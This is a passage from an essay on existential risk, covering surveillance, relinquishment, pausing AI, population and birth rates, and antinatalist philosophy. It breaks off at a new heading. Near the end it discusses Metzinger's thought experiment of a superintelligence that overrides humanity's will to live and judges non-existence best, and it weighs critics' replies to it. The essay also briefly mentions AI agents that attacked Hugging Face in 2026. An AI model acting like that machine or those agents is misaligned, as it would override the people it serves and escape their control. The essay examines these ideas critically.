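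Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the wide range of human motives, policing so effective that no individual or small group could carry out a devastating act, and global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. He sees limited promise in the first two. He thinks policing and global governance together could stabilize most vulnerabilities, but they would require powers that no government has ever had.

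He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so stopping all development would mean stopping nearly all invention, everywhere. He doesn't think this is realistic. If it did succeed, it would cause permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe itself.

Changing motives would help most where only a few actors matter. If only a handful of governments could devastate the world, it would make a great difference if they were as friendly with each other as Finland and Sweden are. But if any single person could do it, the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to zero. Ordinary selfishness is also hard to overcome. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough to resist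 savings of up to 2% would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between 1% and 2%.

### The price of policing and world government

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

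The harm to liberty would be much greater. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would put about 800,000 innocent people in prison.

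Domestic surveillance doesn't stop governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom thinks it might make wars worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on the ability of modern states to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. A global authority could forbid every state to use a dangerous weapon, but it would also be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, there might be no independent country left to show that people could live better. Greaves counts a permanent oppressive world government as an existential catastrophe, so a global authority set up to prevent such catastrophes could cause one.

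Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work either. Bostrom points out that a discovery could become a threat within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. An obvious danger also doesn't guarantee agreement. Both sides in the Cold War knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, perhaps with a rule that several independent parties must consent before anyone can operate it. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, and he doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth the risk.

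Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes that judgment harder, because it includes a disaster that kills 15% of humanity and is over within a generation. A permanent tyranny could easily be worse than that. If a system would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 1% but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should accept it. The case for such drastic powers is much stronger if they would prevent extinction.

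### Relinquishment

Relinquishment means deliberately not developing a technology, or giving it up. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a magazine essay that drew many replies. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but these technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He saw no realistic alternative to limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, even though this meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.

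That precedent gives his argument less support than he needed. The United States gave up a class of weapon but continued biological research, which it wanted for medicine. The same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Sotos remarks that a civilization can abandon any technology, but that biotechnology is unusually hard to abandon because everyone wants cures for disease.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. The transhumanist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.

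The main practical problem with banning a technology is defection. If twenty countries could develop the technology, and each had an independent 95% chance of respecting the ban for the next decade, the chance of all twenty doing so would be only about 36%. Defection does not require malice. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share the same goals judge the evidence differently, so the more of them who can act alone, the more likely it is that someone will go ahead by mistake.

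The history of the atomic bomb shows how a warning can start an arms race. Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. He and Einstein then warned President Roosevelt of the danger, and the American government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the fear that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. According to Bostrom, it would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies.

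Limits on nuclear weapons have still had some success. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had the weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had them. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts. It also helped that the materials are scarce and hard to make, a protection Joy thought the newer technologies would lack.

Giving up a field of research can also mean giving up defences against anyone who continues it. Sotos writes that stopping an engineered disease would require detecting the attack, identifying the organism, and developing and testing a remedy. Factories might have to produce billions of doses, and health workers would have to distribute and administer them before the disease took hold. A country that had abandoned advanced biology could do very little of this. But Sotos thinks that defence generally lags behind attack,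 so the need for defences doesn't justify unrestricted research.

Delaying technology also does harm, because, as Bostrom notes, people are suffering and dying now from causes that better technology could prevent. Someone who gives great weight to these people has a reason to accept more risk for faster progress.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Most of these objections are weaker against narrow limits. Bostrom defends "differential technological development", the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, easier ways of enriching uranium would remove an important barrier to nuclear weapons and, at best, make nuclear power slightly cheaper. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks, by contrast, would mainly protect people.

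This answers Kurzweil's point about inevitability. Even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, people may be able to influence which comes first. If a weapon was developed twenty years before the defence against it, and the annual risk of catastrophe in between was 1%, the total risk would be about 18%. Shortening the gap to five years would cut the total to about 5%, even though both technologies would still be developed.

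The principle depends on being able to tell in advance which inventions are dangerous. Bostrom says it doesn't make sense in his original picture of the urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and that a crowd of people are reaching in at once in search of gold and glory. If attackers still have the advantage when technology has developed as far as it can, the few extra years of preparation gained by following the principle only postpone the danger.

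Another narrow limit is to restrict access. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so not every laboratory would need its own machine. Governments could also require background checks for work in certain laboratories. These checks would be most useful in the first few years after a discovery, when only a few specialists can use it.

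### Pausing artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is currently the technology most prominently proposed for relinquishment, at least temporarily. The Existential Risk Observatory and many AI researchers want to slow or halt development of the most advanced systems. Joy feared technologies that would need no large facilities, but training the most capable AI systems takes enormous data centres, which should make a ban on training easier to enforce. Copying a trained system is much easier than training one, so a pause might have to begin before the dangerous system exists.

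How much a pause would help depends on what people did with the time. If the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, reaching it a year later is no safer unless something else has changed. The most obvious change would be progress in safety research. At the pace that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, six months of research would remove about 40% of all later hazard, reducing a 10% risk to about 6%. But researchers might learn more slowly if they couldn't study the systems that worried them.

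A pause by one company would be much less useful than a pause by all of them, because competitors could catch up and leave the company less time to spend on safety later without falling behind. A pause in development also would not reduce the risk from systems that already exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already running, so preventing similar attacks would require containing existing agents better or limiting their use.

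### Whether standing still is safe

A society that stopped inventing would keep the dangerous technologies it already had. Economists call the lasting danger from these technologies, such as nuclear weapons kept ready to launch, a state risk. Goff (2025) explains that a transition risk, such as the risk from testing the first nuclear weapon, instead disappears once the new technology is established.

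Suppose current technology carries a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. If development stops and the risk stays at that level, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over the first century and 63% over a thousand years. If continued development raises the annual risk to 0.3% for a century, after which better defences reduce it to 0.001%, the chance is about 26% over the first century and 27% over a thousand years. On these assumptions, continuing has the lower cumulative risk over any period longer than about 300 years.

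Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They give two reasons why faster progress could make a catastrophe less likely ever to happen, even if it raises the yearly risk at first. One is that a society spends less time at each level of technology. For example, a dangerous stage that lasts a century with an annual risk of 0.2% carries a total risk of about 18%. Passing through the same stage in fifty years would reduce this to about 10%.

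Their second reason, which Thorstad examined in Aschenbrenner's earlier work, is that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Risk may therefore follow a "Kuznets curve", rising as an economy develops and then falling. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner. The newer work treats technology rather than consumption as the source of risk, which answers much of Thorstad's objection to the earlier model.

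Transition risks complicate the case for speed. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner doesn't change the total. But running many at once could make each one more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to learn from the last. If doubling the pace quadrupled the yearly risk, society would face four times the yearly risk for half as long, doubling the total. Faster growth increases transition risk in such cases, according to a passage from the newest version of the model quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026). Beyond some speed, the total risk can rise, but as long as there is any state risk, the safest speed is still above zero.

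In that version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth could make a society both richer and safer. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weaker one against a short pause, during which little state risk builds up. It also has little bearing on selective limits, because the 2024 result was about an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, whereas differential development would speed up some sectors and slow down others.

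Much of the model's result depends on good policy, so it doesn't show that growth will make the world safe. In the 2024 version, acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. Rivalry is a likely cause of such failure, because a rich country may still build a dangerous weapon if it fears that another will. In his first version, from 2020, Aschenbrenner also found that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

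### Making people more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that our moral instincts, which evolved in small societies with primitive technology, are poorly suited to a world in which actions can affect everyone for centuries. A few states acquired the power to destroy the world in the middle of the twentieth century, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire a similar power in this century. They therefore argue for moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, if necessary with drugs or genetic methods.

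They are especially concerned about enhancing intelligence first, since a morally corrupt minority could use greater intelligence to do more harm. Gordon and Ragonese note in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that, on this view, there is at least one good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement for now if safe and effective moral enhancement is a long way off. That would be a form of relinquishment, and the philosopher John Harris objects that it would delay progress that could save lives. Gordon and Ragonese add that the delay would threaten moral enhancement too, because its development could depend on cognitive progress.

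Even a moral enhancement treatment that worked might not reach the most dangerous people. If 9,900 out of 10,000 dangerous actors accepted it, and the 100 who refused carried nearly all the risk, the odds of survival would hardly improve. People who want to destroy civilization seem unlikely to volunteer. Making the treatment compulsory would require a government to alter its citizens' minds by force, which is at least as great a threat to liberty as making everyone wear a surveillance camera. Moral enhancement looks more useful for reducing ordinary selfishness, and perhaps for improving political leaders, than for stopping the few people who would destroy civilization.

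### Fewer people

Writers who want a smaller population have mostly argued on ecological grounds. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) and the Club of Rome report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) were about food, resources and pollution. Voluntary extinction movements, which want humans to die out, mainly cite the harm humans do to nature.

Proposals to reduce the population so that fewer people could destroy civilization are much harder to find. Bostrom, Sotos and Joy all worry about dangerous individuals, but none of them proposes this. Bostrom explicitly assumes a roughly constant population when he discusses how to change the range of motives in the world. The idea follows most naturally from Cooper's model. As Sotos describes it, the model treats every member of a population of ten billion as a possible attacker, so a smaller population would contain fewer possible attackers.

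The benefit would be small even then. The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP), so halving E only doubles it. If E is proportional to the population, the number of people who ever live doesn't change at all. Call the population N, and let c be the share of people who could end civilization. E is then cN, the average survival time is 1/(cNP), and the expected number of person-years is:

N × 1/(cNP) = 1/(cP)

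The population cancels out. With half as many people, civilization lasts twice as long on average, but each year contains half as many lives. Restricting access reduces c instead, so it extends survival without reducing the population. The following figures assume a P of one in 10 million:

| | Population | Capable actors | Average survival | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 years | 8 trillion |
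| Half the population | 4 billion | 5,000 | 2,000 years | 8 trillion |
| Half the access | 8 billion | 5,000 | 2,000 years | 16 trillion |
| One-hundredth of the access | 8 billion | 100 | 100,000 years | 800 trillion |

Someone who cares only about how long civilization lasts, not how many people live in it, would still see a gain from halving the population, but halving access to the technology would achieve the same gain.

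The calculation also favors population reduction because it leaves out every danger that doesn't depend on the number of people, such as asteroids or a war between two governments. If these added another 0.05% to the annual risk, a population of eight billion could expect about 5.3 trillion person-years, and a population of four billion only 4 trillion. The smaller population would have half as many people alive each year but could expect to last only about 1.5 times as long.

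E, the number of people able to end civilization, depends far more on technology than on population. Sotos puts it at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. The world has added billions of people since those two countries built their arsenals, without a comparable rise in E. A biological discovery that raised E from two to 10,000 would do so without any change in the population.

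Population also changes slowly. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculated that if all births had stopped in 2024, there would still be about 6.5 billion people in 2044 and 4.5 billion in 2064. Even the most extreme policy short of killing would take more than forty years to halve the population. If the number of capable actors per person grew by 2% a year, it would double in about 35 years, before the population had halved, and cancel the benefit of having fewer people.

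### What a smaller population would cost

A smaller population would have fewer scientists to develop defences, which could cancel the reduction in risk. Suppose today's population would take a century to develop a defence, and the annual risk until then is 0.1%. Civilization would have about a 90% chance of surviving that long. Halving the population might halve the annual risk to 0.05%, but if half as many researchers took twice as long, civilization would have to survive two centuries, and its chance would still be about 90%.

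A smaller population would leave fewer survivors after a disaster. If 99.9% of people died, a population of eight billion would leave eight million survivors, and a population of one billion would leave one million, spread over the same planet. More farmland per person would help against famine, but fewer communities would remain from which humanity could recover.

*Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at CEARCH, argues that recovery could be slow and incomplete. If a disaster left one billion people and each woman had four children who survived to adulthood, the population could return to eight billion within three generations. At the growth rates of 1000 to 1500, recovery would take about 2,000 years. The report argues that the faster recovery is unlikely because people who grew up expecting to have one or two children would not suddenly want five. If the survivors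 rebuilt industry quickly, birth rates would probably fall again before the population had fully recovered. The population would then peak at a lower level, leaving less time and fewer researchers to solve the problem of population decline.

The report bases this on patterns in countries that have never been through such a disaster, so the details are speculative. Still, it seems right that a population loss may not reverse, so anyone who reduced the population to get through a dangerous century couldn't assume it would grow back afterwards.

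Governments that have tried to reduce births by force have done great harm. India sterilized millions of people during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, many of them under pressure or threats. From about 1980 to 2015, China limited many couples to one child and enforced the limit with heavy fines, forced sterilizations and forced abortions. Neither government was trying to prevent human extinction. A programme with that aim would have to reach every country, because the remaining dangerous actors could be anywhere. It would therefore need the kind of global authority that Bostrom warns could become a tyranny. That authority could instead restrict access to dangerous technology, which would interfere far less in people's lives.

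Birth rates are falling without such programmes. *Population After a Catastrophe* links the decline to lower child mortality, access to contraception, and women's education and employment, among other causes. It forecasts that the world's population will peak at about ten billion later this century and then shrink.

### Could humanity disappear through falling birth rates?

Swanson and Tayman calculate that if the current decline in birth rates continues, humanity could be extinct by 2394, even without war, disease or machines causing it.

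They divide the world's population into five-year age groups and compare the groups in 2019 and 2024 to find what share of each group survived into the next. To project births, they divide the number of children under five by the number of adults aged 15 to 44. That ratio fell from 0.197 to 0.183 over the five years, a drop of 7.5%. They assume that survival rates stay the same and that the ratio falls by another 7.5% every five years.

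The population hardly changes at first and is still about 7.6 billion in 2074. It then falls to 2.8 billion by 2124, 363 million by 2174 and 17 million by 2224, and nobody is left in 2394. Swanson and Tayman think the end could come around 2359, when there would be nobody under 65 to grow food or care for the old. Using United Nations data, they get 2430. The choice of data therefore makes little difference, but the comparison doesn't test the assumption about births, which is the same in both calculations.

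That assumption requires one five-year fall to repeat for centuries. The United Nations puts the current world fertility rate at about 2.25 children per woman. If it fell by the same ratio every five years, it would be below 0.5 within a century and about 0.1 within two. At that rate, about nine out of ten women would have no children, even if each mother had only one. Data from 2019 to 2024, a period that includes a pandemic, cannot show that birth rates will fall that low.

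Swanson and Tayman consider it implausible that countries with low fertility will return to replacement level, the rate of about 2.1 children per woman at which each generation replaces itself. They may be right, but their projection of extinction by 2394 also depends on fertility continuing to fall. Low fertility alone could still end humanity, but much more slowly. The United Nations expects a rate of about 1.84 in 2100. If the rate stayed there, each generation would be about 12% smaller than the last. With generations of 30 years, the population would take roughly 500 years to fall from ten billion to one billion, and around 5,000 years to disappear.

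A world average also hides groups with different birth rates. A community of one million people that grew by 1% a year would have about 40 million members by 2394. *Population After a Catastrophe* points out that children don't always keep their parents' customs and that such groups tend to become less distinctive as they grow, so their growth may not be enough to reverse the global decline. But humanity would die out only if all of these groups did too.

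Swanson and Tayman expect the collapse of health care and the economy to bring extinction sooner. *Population After a Catastrophe* suggests that collapse could instead lead to more births. If too few people remained to maintain industry, societies might return to a pre-industrial way of life, in which families have usually been large, and their populations could begin to grow again. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that their projection follows a single path and doesn't account for uncertainty, and they recommend testing other assumptions about births and deaths.

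## The argument that ending intelligent life would end suffering

Most people would consider human extinction a terrible loss, even if it happened only because people stopped having children. Some philosophers would welcome it, because people who never exist can't suffer. Their arguments are one way to defend the premise that continued intelligent life brings more harm than good. These arguments are based on the suffering in people's own lives, not on the harm people do to animals or nature.

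David Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone who does so. Negative utilitarians rank whole outcomes by how much suffering they contain, and give happiness much less weight than suffering, or none. A person can accept either view and reject the other.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, restates the four judgements behind his best-known argument:

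1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. When pleasure is absent, that is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

He uses them to compare a world in which a person exists with one in which she never does:

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
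| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and no worse as far as pleasure is concerned, because the missing pleasure deprives nobody. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure a life contains. On his view, even someone who lived for a century in great happiness and had one headache would have been harmed by coming into existence, though perhaps only very slightly.

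When Benatar calls the absence of pain "good", he means it is better than the pain would have been, judged by the interests of the person who would have felt it. He doesn't mean that a person who never exists enjoys that absence. When he calls the absence of pleasure "not bad", he means it is no worse than the pleasure would have been.

A critic can ask why Benatar doesn't treat pleasure the same way as pain. If an absent pain is better for the person who would have felt it, an absent pleasure ought to be worse for the person who would have enjoyed it. Suppose a life would contain 10 units of pain and 30 of pleasure. If both count in the same way, creating that life brings a net gain of 20, but Benatar counts the 10 units of pain against creating it and gives no credit for the 30 units of pleasure.

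He replies that his asymmetry is the best explanation of four other beliefs that many people hold:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to decide against having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret for a child's sake that a happy child was never born.
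- We are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

The philosopher David Boonin explains our duties about having children without relying on the asymmetry. He proposes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make a choice that leaves an actual person worse off. Creating a miserable child does this, but deciding against having a happy child doesn't, because that child is never an actual person.

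Benatar answers that this explains only what we ought to do, and three of his four examples aren't about duties. He also asks why the principle should forbid making actual people worse off without also requiring us to choose what creates an actual person who is better off, which would give us a duty to have happy children. This is a fair challenge, but Benatar's own asymmetry is open to a similar one, since he treats it as a fundamental moral truth and doesn't derive it. The island example is also less one-sided than it looks, because we neither mourn the happy people missing from it nor celebrate the absence of pain there.

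### Does the conclusion follow?

Some critics dispute the step from the four judgements to the conclusion. Thaddeus Metz argues that even if Benatar's asymmetry holds, we need to know how much good and bad a life contains before we can call its creation a harm. Benatar replies that the amounts are irrelevant once we accept that absent pleasure is no worse than present pleasure.

That makes the argument valid, but it also makes the fourth judgement much harder to accept. Most people would agree that we needn't pity someone who never existed for missing out on pleasure. Benatar needs the much stronger claim that, even as far as pleasure is concerned, her never existing is no worse than her having a wonderful life. Much of his argument's appeal seems to come from the weaker claim. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts that there is an asymmetry but denies that it shows it is better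 never to have existed.

Benatar illustrates his reasoning with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks this ability but never falls ill. The ability is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is only a means to an end, whereas pleasure is good in itself, so the absence of pleasure might be a loss. Benatar responds that his argument doesn't depend on the analogy. He adds that pleasure can be good in itself for those who exist even if it isn't good for there to be more beings to feel it. Philosophers often draw this distinction between making existing people happy and creating more happy people.

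Benatar allows an exception that creates a further difficulty. Campbell Brown, another critic, quotes his statement that a life with only good in it is "neither a harm nor a benefit", so that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. On Benatar's view, never existing is as good as a dull life without any pain, and better than a wonderful life with a single pinprick. If all three belong in one ranking, the dull life must be better than the wonderful one, which is very hard to believe. Benatar could deny that they belong in one ranking, because missing pleasures count against a life once somebody exists to miss them. But then it is less clear what "better" means in "better never to have been".

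### Whether lives are worse than people think

Even if the asymmetry is sound, the harm of coming into existence might be trivial. If one headache were the only harm in a child's life, the parents' wish to have a child could easily justify it. Benatar's second argument is that the harm is very great, even for people who think their lives are going well.

In *Better Never to Have Been*, David Benatar points to everyday discomforts such as hunger and tiredness, and to illness, grief and the prospect of death. He thinks people underestimate these harms because they remember good experiences more easily than bad ones and get used to their circumstances. He also thinks they overlook troubles that everyone shares because they judge their lives by comparison with other people's.

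This argument doesn't depend on the asymmetry. Someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally would agree that creating a life with 30 units of pain and 10 of pleasure is worse than creating nobody. Someone who thinks that preventing harm matters more than conferring benefits when creating people would reach the same conclusion about some lives with less pain.

The obvious objection is that most people are glad to be alive. Benatar replies that their judgement is biased, and he may well be right that it is too favourable. But the existence of a bias doesn't show how large the error is. If someone rates her life at 8 on a scale from −10 to 10, and her tendency to remember good things has added 3 points, the corrected rating is still 5. To show that nearly all lives are bad, Benatar needs a way of measuring them that doesn't depend on what people say.

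The philosopher David Matheson argues that Benatar rates human lives so low because he compares them with the best life we can conceive. By that standard, every painting would be bad, because we can imagine a better one. This comparison can show that life is imperfect, but not that it is worse than nothing. How well a life goes probably also depends partly on what the person living it values, in which case her own opinion is more than an unreliable measure of how good her life is.

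Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He thinks death is bad for the person who dies, so his arguments against creating people are not arguments for ending the lives of people who already exist.

### Forms of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians can compare a world with people in it to an empty one and ask which contains less suffering, without having to show that coming into existence harms anyone. Whether the empty world is better depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering. Ord distinguishes four views on this in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013).

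On the absolute view, only suffering counts. On the lexical view, happiness also has value, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering at all, so it can only break ties. These two are the strict forms. On the threshold view, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but beyond a certain amount of suffering, no happiness can. On the weighted view, which Ord calls "weak", enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering gets more weight.

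Suppose an inhabited world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, and an empty world contains neither. Classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, appears for comparison. The threshold view here gives them equal weight below the threshold:

| View | Inhabited world | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 1,000 − 300 = 700 | Inhabited |
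| Weighted, suffering counts double | 1,000 − 600 = 400 | Inhabited |
| Weighted, suffering counts five times | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | Empty |
| Threshold, suffering stays below it | 1,000 − 300 = 700 | Inhabited |
| Threshold, suffering goes beyond it | Happiness can't compensate | Empty |
| Lexical | Happiness can't compensate | Empty |
| Absolute | −300 | Empty |

The empty world would be better under the strict forms even if the inhabited one had a billion units of happiness and one pinprick. It would be better under the weighted form only if suffering counts more than about 3.3 times as much as happiness, a threshold that depends entirely on how much of each there is. With 1,300 units of suffering instead of 300, the empty world would be better even under classical utilitarianism.

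Someone who holds a threshold view would probably judge the present world to be worse than an empty one, because some people suffer terribly. But they could prefer an inhabited world if technology or better institutions eliminated extreme suffering. Ord thinks David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, holds a threshold view.

### Ord's objections and the replies

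Ord objects to the absolute view by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose everything except the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Someone who thinks only suffering counts has no reason to prevent this. The lexical view does give a reason, but it would require sacrificing the utopia to spare one inhabitant from pricking her thumb on a rose thorn.

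The threshold view avoids both results, so Ord argues against it using a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 100 steps, each at most doubling the badness, agony would be at most about 10^30 times as bad. If a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, and the value of happiness can grow without limit, then enough happiness can outweigh the agony.

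A defender of the threshold can avoid this only by accepting a sudden break in the series or a limit on how much good happiness can do. Ord finds these options unintuitive but admits that someone might accept one. A break would seem less arbitrary at the point where a sufferer would give up anything to stop the pain, though even that point may not be precise.

Ord objects to the weighted view on the grounds that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it means for suffering to count double. A commenter posting as Benthamite on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that we could build the happiest and the most miserable possible brains from the same number of particles, and call each experience one unit. This provides a scale but doesn't explain why the number of particles should matter morally.

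Ord thinks one problem affects every form of negative utilitarianism. People often accept some suffering for greater happiness, for instance by training for a race. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, and this would improve all their lives. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the exchange has a value of 10 − 15 = −5, so it is bad under negative utilitarianism even though it is good for everybody. Ord also objects that, on views that give most lives negative value, a health service would often do harm by saving people.

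The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022) responds that Ord set out to criticize the view that suffering matters more than happiness, and that many people who hold it aren't utilitarians. They can also accept rules against killing, and so reject the conclusion that negative utilitarians should destroy the world, which R. N. Smart first drew as an objection. The critique also disputes Ord's claim that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. It cites several who endorsed that view or something close to it, including Thomas Metzinger. Knutsson (2016) also criticizes Ord for making strong claims without pointing readers to published work that challenges them.

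Classical utilitarianism also has disturbing implications. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the theory would approve of creating any amount of extreme suffering if this made enough very happy people even happier. The Center reports that Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many of the usual objections to that view have counterparts against the classical version. These problems weaken the case for classical utilitarianism as an alternative, but they don't make the negative version more plausible, since both could be wrong.

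The case of the willing athlete suggests a possible compromise. Karl Popper, whose remarks in 1945 inspired the name "negative utilitarianism", objected especially to outweighing one person's pain with another person's pleasure. One could reject such trade-offs between people and still allow people to accept suffering for their own benefit. This view would avoid Ord's last objection, but having children would remain a difficult case, because a child can't agree in advance to the suffering in her life. Seana Shiffrin argues that we may presume someone's consent to protect her from harm, but not merely to give her a benefit.

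### Häyry and Sukenick's argument from later generations

In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), the philosopher Matti Häyry and the antinatalist activist Amanda Sukenick look for an argument that will persuade more people. They are sympathetic to the standard arguments, but describe the argument from poor quality of life as "unconvincing", the asymmetry argument as "incomprehensible" and the consent argument as "complicated".

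Häyry and Sukenick begin with the principle that it is wrong to contribute knowingly or carelessly to severe pain, deep anguish or hopeless helplessness, unless other considerations outweigh this. Parents usually reply that their own child will probably be fine. Häyry and Sukenick answer that the child may have children too, and so on for thousands of years, until a descendant has a truly miserable life. They call this descendant the "Omelas child", after Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery.

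Small chances of a miserable life add up over generations, much as small annual risks build up to probable extinction. Suppose each descendant has a one in 1,000 chance of a miserable life. If a couple has two children, and every descendant also has two, there will be 2,046 descendants within ten generations, and an 87% chance that at least one of them will be miserable. As with extinction, the result isn't certain if the chance falls fast enough from one generation to the next.

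Parents could persuade their children not to have children, but Häyry and Sukenick think this burdens the children with a painful decision. If parents instead raise them to believe that having children is what gives life meaning, they restrict their children's freedom to choose another kind of life. The "self-corruption" in the title is that parents give their own lives meaning by passing on this belief, which they or their ancestors invented.

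Their argument has two weaknesses. First, it makes parents responsible for the choices of people who will live centuries later, and the same reasoning seems to apply to people other than parents. A doctor who saves a child's life also makes it possible for that child to have descendants, and hardly anyone thinks this counts against saving her. Second, Häyry and Sukenick give little weight to the other 2,045 descendants. They reply that nobody may sacrifice one person for the good of the rest. But if the parents have no children, none of these descendants will exist, so the choice doesn't rescue the one and leave the others as they were. The claim about upbringing is more limited. It may be a good reason not to press children to become parents, but people can have children without pressing them to do that.

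### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that surpasses humans in both science and moral reasoning. People accept it as an authority on ethics. It respects their interests and the values they gave it, so its goals are neither hostile nor badly specified.

The machine discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realize, and that biological creatures almost never have as much good experience as bad. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and infers from people's own values that reducing suffering should come first. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Humans can't see this because of their "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to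 stay alive. The machine then "decides to act benevolently".

Metzinger doesn't say what the machine does next. Häyry and Sukenick describe a machine that could painlessly wipe out humanity, but Metzinger's essay never says that the machine kills anyone. He notes that antinatalists generally don't call for killing and might argue that people should stop having children, so that humanity ends peacefully. Later he imagines the machine gently presenting its findings and trying to persuade people.

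He insists the story is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He wants to show that a rational and altruistic being could conceivably arrive at antinatalism, and to make people think harder about their moral intuitions. He also allows that the machine's finding about suffering might be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps developed with the machine's help, might give human lives more good experience than bad. Wild animals would still suffer.

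The scenario shows that its conclusion is conceivable, but not that it is likely true, because Metzinger assumes the machine's most important discovery. Existence bias would explain why people would reject the conclusion even if it were right, but they would also reject it if it were wrong, so their resistance isn't evidence either way.

Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* (2017), questions whether the machine could discover our true values. Its makers would first have to decide what counts as ethics. If it learned values from the choices people make, it would never conclude that their wish to go on living is a bias. If it worked out what better-informed people would want, the answer would depend on how it resolved their conflicting desires. Gloor also thinks Metzinger considers only how good or bad people's experiences feel and leaves out their life goals. Someone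 might reasonably want to finish raising a family or writing a book even if it brought her more distress than pleasure.

### What these authors conclude about having children

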